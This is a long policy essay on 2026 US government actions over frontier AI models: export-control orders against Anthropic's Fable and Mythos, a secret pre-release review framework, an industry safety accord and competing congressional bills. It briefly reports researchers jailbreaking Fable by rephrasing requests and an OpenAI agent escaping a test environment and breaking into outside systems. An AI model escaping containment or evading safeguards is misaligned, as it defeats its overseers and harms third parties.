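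On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one, trained on rewritten rules. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable would now usually answer questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, Opus 5, so Fable remained of little use for developing drugs. Anthropic argues that dangerous and useful work can be hard to tell apart in these fields. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

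Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. The company had commercial reasons to reduce interruptions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

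Better classifiers explain only part of that drop. Anthropic also changed the rules, so that Fable 5.1 may search for software vulnerabilities, though it still hands penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus. In June, the government had acted after researchers got Fable to find vulnerabilities by rephrasing their requests. Less than three months later the public model would do most of the same work for anyone who asked. Either the original finding was as minor as Anthropic said, or the world's defenses and the competing models had changed a lot over the summer. The first explanation seems more likely to me​

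## Does export-control law cover access to an AI model?

Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the June controls without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose them. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". So his department apparently still holds that a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export, even in the United States. No court has ruled on that view. Under the rules as they stood in June, the department had a strong claim to control the weights, an arguable claim over some dangerous answers, and a weak claim over ordinary use, which was most of what the order stopped.

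### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls mostly work through public rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of sensitive items and the license requirements for each. BIS can also use an is-informed letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a license for a named item. This requirement takes effect without the public comment period that a new rule normally involves.

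Commerce fairly regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Nvidia got one in 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. The letters usually concern sales to particular risky buyers, but Anthropic's covered every foreign person in the world.

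BIS can send an is-informed letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the July House hearing that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global reported. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve one Canadian customer, more departments would have had a formal say than in the decision to cut off all its Canadian customers.

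A fast procedure is useful because a public rule that takes months cannot stop a shipment leaving tomorrow. But other companies cannot read a private letter to learn what the government objects to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy this way.

### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and each has a gap.

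Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a license for "specific exports" of any item under the regulations, even one that isn't on the public control list. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia, Venezuela or another listed country. The full text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items. This probably doesn't matter much here, because a risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence organization, such as Russia's GRU, is enough by itself.

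BIS reviews applications under this section with a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless there is a good reason not to. So although Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license, Anthropic had little reason to expect one.

The larger problem is that the risk comes from listed countries, but the ban covers all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The government could fairly answer that a Russian officer might otherwise open an account through a front company in Canada, but he could still use one in Delaware because the order did not restrict American customers.

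The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Fable and Mythos fit that description well. But in their June letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members cited a neighboring paragraph that, they wrote, requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. They asked whether Lutnick had followed it. Kessler's testimony doesn't fully answer their question, because he was describing is-informed letters in general, and the emerging-technology provision may have its own requirements.

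Even if both provisions apply, they only let the government control exports. Neither makes the use of a hosted model an export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

### A question typed in Ohio

Suppose a Brazilian engineer in Columbus, Ohio, asks Fable 5 why her program keeps crashing. She has a work visa but no green card, so she counts as a foreign person. Her question goes to a server in Virginia, where the model computes an answer and sends it back to her screen.

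Because nothing has left the country, any export was a deemed export to Brazil, which requires the release of "technology" or source code. The government therefore has to show that she received one or the other.

One question is whether the model counts as "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The weights are the part of the model most likely to qualify. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Treating the whole model as technology would be new, according to Mayer Brown. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before AI models like Claude existed. Lutnick also did not identify the other items that people would need Fable to develop or use.

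Commerce had tried to control weights once before, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) summarizes the rule. It required a license to send many countries the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights without a license to anywhere except countries under an arms embargo.

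In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. It is unclear whether the rule was fully rescinded. The Harvard essay treats it as rescinded, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also says that BIS does not currently enforce the entry for weights on its control list. A control on weights may therefore still exist in law. But even if BIS fully enforced it, it would not have affected the engineer in Ohio, because she never receives the weights. Lutnick's letter went much further than this rule, which his department had dropped as too burdensome.

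So the government's case depends on the word "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. The engineer sees an explanation of her bug but learns nothing about Fable's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model to her.

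The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the readable form that programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, the nearly unreadable form that computers run. Anthropic could therefore give the engineer a complete copy of an ordinary program in object code without making a deemed export. It would be strange if letting her use a program without giving her a copy counted as one.

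The government's argument is fairly strong for Anthropic's foreign employees whose work gives them access to the weights. But the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official interviewed in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026). Rozenshtein adds that keeping foreign researchers away from a model might exclude the people who know how to fix it.

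### What BIS told cloud companies

If the engineer flies home and asks the same question from São Paulo, the answer crosses a border, and the government no longer needs the deemed-export rule. But it has to overcome three advisory opinions in which BIS told companies how export rules apply to cloud computing.

In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Cloud companies have relied on this for years. But HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

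In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company does not make a deemed export of its customers' files by letting a foreign national maintain the servers that store them. But other controlled software or technology on those servers could still be covered, according to a summary by the lawyer DeButts (2014). That would presumably include the weights, which belong to Anthropic and not to its customers.

The third opinion covers the service most similar to a hosted AI model. A company asked about letting customers use software on a server in the United States without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software" in this arrangement, even when the users are foreign governments.

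These opinions are the best evidence against the June order, but critics can overstate them. BIS wrote them for particular facts and warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company in the 2009 case rented out machines and could not see what customers ran on them, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer. BIS also wrote in 2014 that there "may be export of technology in this context", which could matter a lot if Fable gives a user information that the export rules control.

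### The risk of copying

A foreign lab can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this. The government could argue that access to a model therefore amounts to a release of the technology inside it.

The Harvard essay responds to the distillation argument by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. An engineer can sometimes recover something like the source code from object code, though this is difficult and inefficient, and the regulations still exclude object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make one answer about a crashing program a release.

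The comparison is less helpful if distillation works much better than reverse engineering, as the government may well think. That would be a reason to write a new rule and to look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, wherever those customers come from. A ban on foreigners would be poorly targeted, because the Brazilian engineer's question contributes almost nothing to a copy of the model, while an American working for a foreign lab could ask millions of questions.

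### When the answer itself is dangerous

The government's best argument is that export controls cover some of Fable's answers. Suppose the engineer asks for a program that breaks into a hospital's billing system, and a jailbreak gets her request past Fable's classifiers. Rozenshtein suggests that the answer might count as technology if it is information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. On this theory, it doesn't matter that Fable's weights stayed in Virginia, because Anthropic released the answer when it appeared on her screen.

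Export-control law seems to cover at least some of a model's answers. A company could need a license to email controlled technical instructions to a foreign engineer, and it would be odd if it could avoid that requirement by having a model write them.

But a license requirement for certain answers is much narrower than one for a model. Lutnick named Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Most of Fable's output has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to argue that only a complete ban would work, because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Anthropic and the White House disagreed in June about whether the safeguards could do this. The argument would also apply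 to every other company whose model might give a foreigner the same answer, but Commerce is not known to have sent those companies a letter.

### The exception for published software

Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which excludes published, widely available software from the regulations. Fable was certainly available widely enough. The Harvard essay calls this exception "a plausible out" and relates it to free-speech values that raise a separate constitutional question.

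The publication exception looks weaker than the argument about release, and the two are hard to combine. Anthropic would want to argue that there is no export because its users never receive the model, but it would then have trouble claiming that it had published the model to those same users. Lawyers can argue both in the alternative, but a judge might notice the inconsistency. The exception is even less useful for the restricted Mythos 5.

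### Laws that fit better

Some existing rules do cover services. The 2009 opinion warned that a cloud provider could still break the law if it knew that its service would directly help somebody build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explained that the 2018 act also calls for controls on what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services. An order based on those controls would not have needed to treat access as an export. It would presumably have covered only customers linked to foreign military intelligence, and Anthropic could have kept serving the engineer in Ohio.

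The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers law behind those sanctions forbids controls on "informational materials", and according to the Harvard essay, a model's answers might qualify. The essay describes this law as an even weaker basis for controlling access than the export regulations.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Every developer would then know what to expect, which would be a clear improvement over private letters. But the listing would not by itself settle whether using a listed model is an export.

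Congress could settle that question, and the House has tried to with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 act. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's main target was chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which endorses the bill, says it would stop foreign adversaries from using the cloud to access advanced chips they are barred from buying.

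The bill would also cover the engineer. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The engineer would be in Ohio and the model in Virginia, so her location would fit the definition even though both are in the United States, and it would not matter whether Anthropic had released anything. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. It is less clear whether a private letter to one company would trigger the duty to inform them.

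Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat H.R. 2683 as a sign that the government currently lacks the power to control remote access. If export law already covered such access, the House would have had little reason to pass the bill. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 doesn't determine what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own opinions are more persuasive. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill in the Senate Banking Committee in August.

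### Legion's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion, an American litigation-software company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law, and that it violated the law on how agencies make decisions. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to block it in the meantime with a preliminary injunction.

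A week later Lutnick lifted the controls. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), posted on July 31. Legion might have tried to continue, since Lutnick had kept the option of reimposing the license requirement. But courts are usually reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in force, and Legion already had what it wanted. According to Spencer Fane, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that the case "was never just about Legion", but it ended without a ruling that the next company to receive such a letter could rely on.

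Anthropic was the obvious company to challenge the order, but it negotiated instead and had its models back in less than three weeks. HSF Kramer suggests that other developers may get faster results by negotiating too. If they do, courts may not decide for a long time whether export-control law covers access to an AI model.

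## Do developers now need government approval in practice?

Congress has not required developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, and President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 rules out such a requirement. But ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Critics say the United States now has a de facto licensing system. They have a good case that officials can stop a major release, but "license" may not be the right word for a process that gives developers so little in return.

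### The executive order

Most of the order is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure against hackers who use AI. Section 3 concerns new models. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. Federal agencies had 60 days to design them, along with a voluntary framework that would let developers do three things:

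1. Ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Help officials choose those partners, which would get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though some news reports describe it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how much longer the public waits. A company that handed over a model on September 1 and allowed the full 30 days would give it to its partners on October 1 and to everyone else some time later. Officials get time with the model, but the order doesn't give them a decision to make about it or specify what happens if they dislike what they find.

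Section 3 of the order ends with a sentence stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limits only what section 3 authorizes, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order. The action went against the spirit of the order but probably not its text, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on export-control law. Anthropic could not have used the licensing sentence in court anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

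Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) notes reports that David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him before he postponed it. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), so the 30-day limit, at least, looks like a concession to industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version.

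Anthropic and OpenAI already had voluntary agreements to show major models to the Commerce Department's standards institute for testing before release, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a similar deal between those three companies and CAISI. The order added the NSA, a secret threshold and a role for officials in deciding who gets a model first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order stops short of licensing. Its greater concern is that the order will achieve too little, because developers might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

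### A framework that few people have read

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete. The next day, staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed it at the White House and learned that the administration did not plan to publish it. Officials did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even the companies that have seen it mostly rely on memory. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know.

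What the public does know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Those who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described these features:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them once they are out.
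- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their final form. This makes sense because developers often add safeguards late, and testing an early version would reveal little about them. But officials then raise any objections after the company has planned its launch, when delay is expensive, which gives them more leverage than one would expect in a voluntary process.

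One of Axios' sources summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for three or four companies that talk to officials every week. But a startup that wasn't at the August meeting could build a closed model that turns out to be unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. It couldn't read the framework or look up the threshold, which is classified, and it would have no obvious office to call. It could easily release a covered model without realizing it, or delay a harmless one unnecessarily.

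People in the industry immediately worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). In September, Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the document published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

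A White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A better argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers could otherwise train a model to pass them, and adversaries could learn which abilities the NSA worries about. But that argument doesn't apply to the procedure, because telling a startup whom to contact, how long a review takes and how to dispute the result wouldn't help developers cheat or reveal the NSA's concerns to adversaries.

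Excluding open-weight models is also strange on safety grounds. Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, so open models seem to need a review before release more than hosted ones do.

### What happened in the autumn

By early September, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. If the framework covers any model, it should cover this one. Axios reported the release alongside a list of unanswered questions about the framework, but did not describe a government review of Astra. Officials might have tested it for the full 30 days, for less, or not at all. Since the process is secret, the public would learn of a review only if the company or an official mentioned it.

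There is slightly more evidence of official influence over Anthropic, which in September was still limiting its newest Mythos model to American organizations.

No order like the one against Anthropic has become public since June. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration is "individually approving the release of the latest AI models", but its evidence is one order and one request, both from the same month. These cases are important because they involved the two companies with perhaps the strongest models, but they don't show that every major release since then has needed federal approval.

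The New York Times reported that in December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. This is some evidence that developers can still give officials less than they ask for, although the request concerned research rather than the release of a model, and it isn't public how hard the NSA pressed.

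### The accord and the auditors

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point safety document titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, to bring in outside evaluators, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

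Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londoño, the Cato Institute commentator who had criticized the June controls, describes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

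The accord therefore points away from licensing, since it asks companies to check themselves and does not require officials to approve releases. But it came with a new task force to oversee it, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The task force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". One of them, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

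On December 3 the task force and the six signers (with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns) set dates for the September promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
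| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, then receive no report for a year. It is also a bit odd that the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. The parties have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to detailed public standards. Without similar standards, an AI auditor might only check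 whether a company has followed its own rules.

Even so, the deadlines could matter. An auditor's report would give officials something specific to cite the next time they want to delay a model. A company that misses a date has to explain itself to an administration that has already shut down a competitor's products.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress summarizes the critics' case: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk (Gao (高), 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The administration says that companies participate voluntarily and that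 OpenAI never needed permission to launch GPT-5.6.

An ordinary license, such as approval for a new drug, has five features: the company needs permission before it acts, the standards for getting permission are public, officials can refuse, they can punish a company that goes ahead anyway, and the company can appeal. The review of AI models has only some of these features.

| Mark | On paper | In practice |
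|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Not required | OpenAI delayed its public launch at officials' request |
| Stated standards | Classified threshold for review; no known standard for release | Anthropic got its models back on partly undisclosed terms |
| Power to refuse | None in the executive order | Commerce used export-control law to stop two models |
| Penalty | None for skipping the review | Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties |
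| Right of appeal | None in the executive order | One customer sued and dropped the case once access returned |

The critics' argument is strongest on refusal and penalties. But both depend on the export-control letter, and the government's legal argument for applying export rules to a hosted model is weak. The threat can still change what developers do, even if it wouldn't hold up in court, as long as they would rather negotiate than sue. So far they have had good reasons to negotiate, since a lawsuit could take years and a frontier model may be out of date in months.

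The lack of standards and appeals is alarming, but strictly speaking it is a reason to think, contrary to the critics' argument, that this isn't a licensing system. A license restrains the government as well as the applicant, because a company that meets the standard can expect to get one and rely on it until officials find grounds to revoke it. Telling officials about Fable in advance did not protect Anthropic in June, and a developer that completes the 30-day review gets no promise of better treatment.

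"Veto" seems to me a more accurate word than "license" for the government's power. The administration is right that, for most companies and most models, nobody needs permission, and even a leading developer breaks no known law by skipping the review. But if officials decide that a powerful hosted model is dangerous, they can probably get it delayed or withdrawn without having to publish their reasons.

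A veto without rules is easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one, or delaying a model that competes with a company the president's family has invested in. It gives no evidence that either has happened. The public would struggle to find out if either did, because the choice of partners and the reasons for a delay can both stay secret.

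The administration's best defense is that it had to act before Congress did. Models that find thousands of software flaws were arriving within months, while a licensing statute could take years to pass and might burden far more companies. The three leading developers commented on a draft of the framework, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to it. Some of them may well value the government's help with testing. But urgency is a better reason for starting without a statute than for keeping the framework secret months later.

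The argument over the word "licensing" makes the two sides seem further apart on the power itself than they are. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, the company with the most reason to resent the veto, also supports letting the government block high-risk models, according to Gao. Both object to a power with no published rules.

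The best test of whether approval is now mandatory would be for a leading developer to release a covered model without showing it to officials, or to ignore a request to wait. No company has publicly tried either.

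## What do existing and proposed laws require before release?

No American law in force requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would require permission or at least let officials stop a dangerous release. China already makes companies file a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and since August the European Union has been able to order a model off its market.

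### Three bills for a new regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ on who runs the tests and whether a company has to wait for an answer.

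Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced MONITOR on December 3. It is the closest of the three to a drug license, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. Unlike the current review, it would end in a decision on whether to approve the release.

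Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before "internal or external deployment". A model is deployed internally when the company's own staff or software agents start using it before customers can buy it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

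SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Neither power is a release license, so a company might comply with every release rule and still break a limit on how fast it may develop its next model.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July. It was the core of a 269-page draft on AI policy, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Outside organizations would verify what companies do, but the bill has no binding federal safety standards. This makes it easier to adapt as models change, but verifiers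 could reasonably disagree about how safe a model has to be.

### Testing before release is sometimes too late

An incident in July shows why SAFE covers internal use. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including some at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent was using two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype that a rule applying only at release would not have covered.

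But SAFE's tests might not have prevented the incident either, because it happened during a test. OpenAI had left some safeguards off to see what the models could do. A law that requires more testing of dangerous models without rules for containing them during tests could produce more incidents like it. Government evaluators inside the company might notice weak containment sooner than an outside auditor, but they would also be under pressure to finish the tests on time.

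### Who should run the tests?

In separate Senate negotiations, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was again over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

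Government testers can use classified information about what foreign hackers are trying to do, and they don't depend on AI companies for business. Independent organizations can hire faster and pay more, so they may keep up better with the number of new models, but someone has to fund them. A bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to lawmakers would let developers pay for evaluations, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would stop developers from paying only for favorable results, but evaluators would still hope to be hired again the next year, which is a familiar problem with financial auditors.

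OpenAI has proposed a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. CAISI's capacity would matter because the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's staffing.

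Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government can test six models a month and companies submit ten. Under the deadline in OpenAI's proposal, four models a month would reach the public without a finished evaluation, exposing people to any dangers the testers hadn't yet found. A strict approval rule would instead delay developers and their customers, with twelve models waiting after three months if submissions didn't slow down. Congress could reduce both the risk and the delay by funding more testers, or by covering so few models that no queue forms.

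SAFE has a different timing problem, because most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the main requirements would start to apply to companies in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait". Some delay makes sense, because the government would have to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models. But during those 18 months the secretary could stop a model before there were any standards to judge it by. That would be uncomfortably similar to June 2026, though with a much firmer legal basis.

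### How dangerous must a model be?

Several of these measures set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses these numbers. So does the July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which applies them to a single incident, such as a model helping somebody develop a biological weapon.

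The effect of the numbers depends on where they appear in a law. In SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text, they help define the risks that a company must plan for. A company can plan for a remote risk at modest cost, so a broad definition does little harm. In Anthropic's draft, they limit when the government can act. Officials could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of harm on that scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

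That standard is hard to meet. The government could hardly have withdrawn Fable 5 on the Amazon report alone, since nothing in the public evidence suggests that 50 people were about to be hurt. The rule might also not cover a model that steadily helped thousands of small-time criminals, if no single risk was both imminent and large enough.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Requiring a judge's decision would protect companies that officials dislike, and Anthropic has had reason to want that protection. But because the 72 hours start only when the assessment ends, a three-week assessment would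 delay both the report and the judge's decision.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That depends on what officials can do now. The draft would give them a new power if export-control law doesn't reach hosted models, but it would also take away much of the power they use in practice if companies keep obeying them anyway. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the bill.

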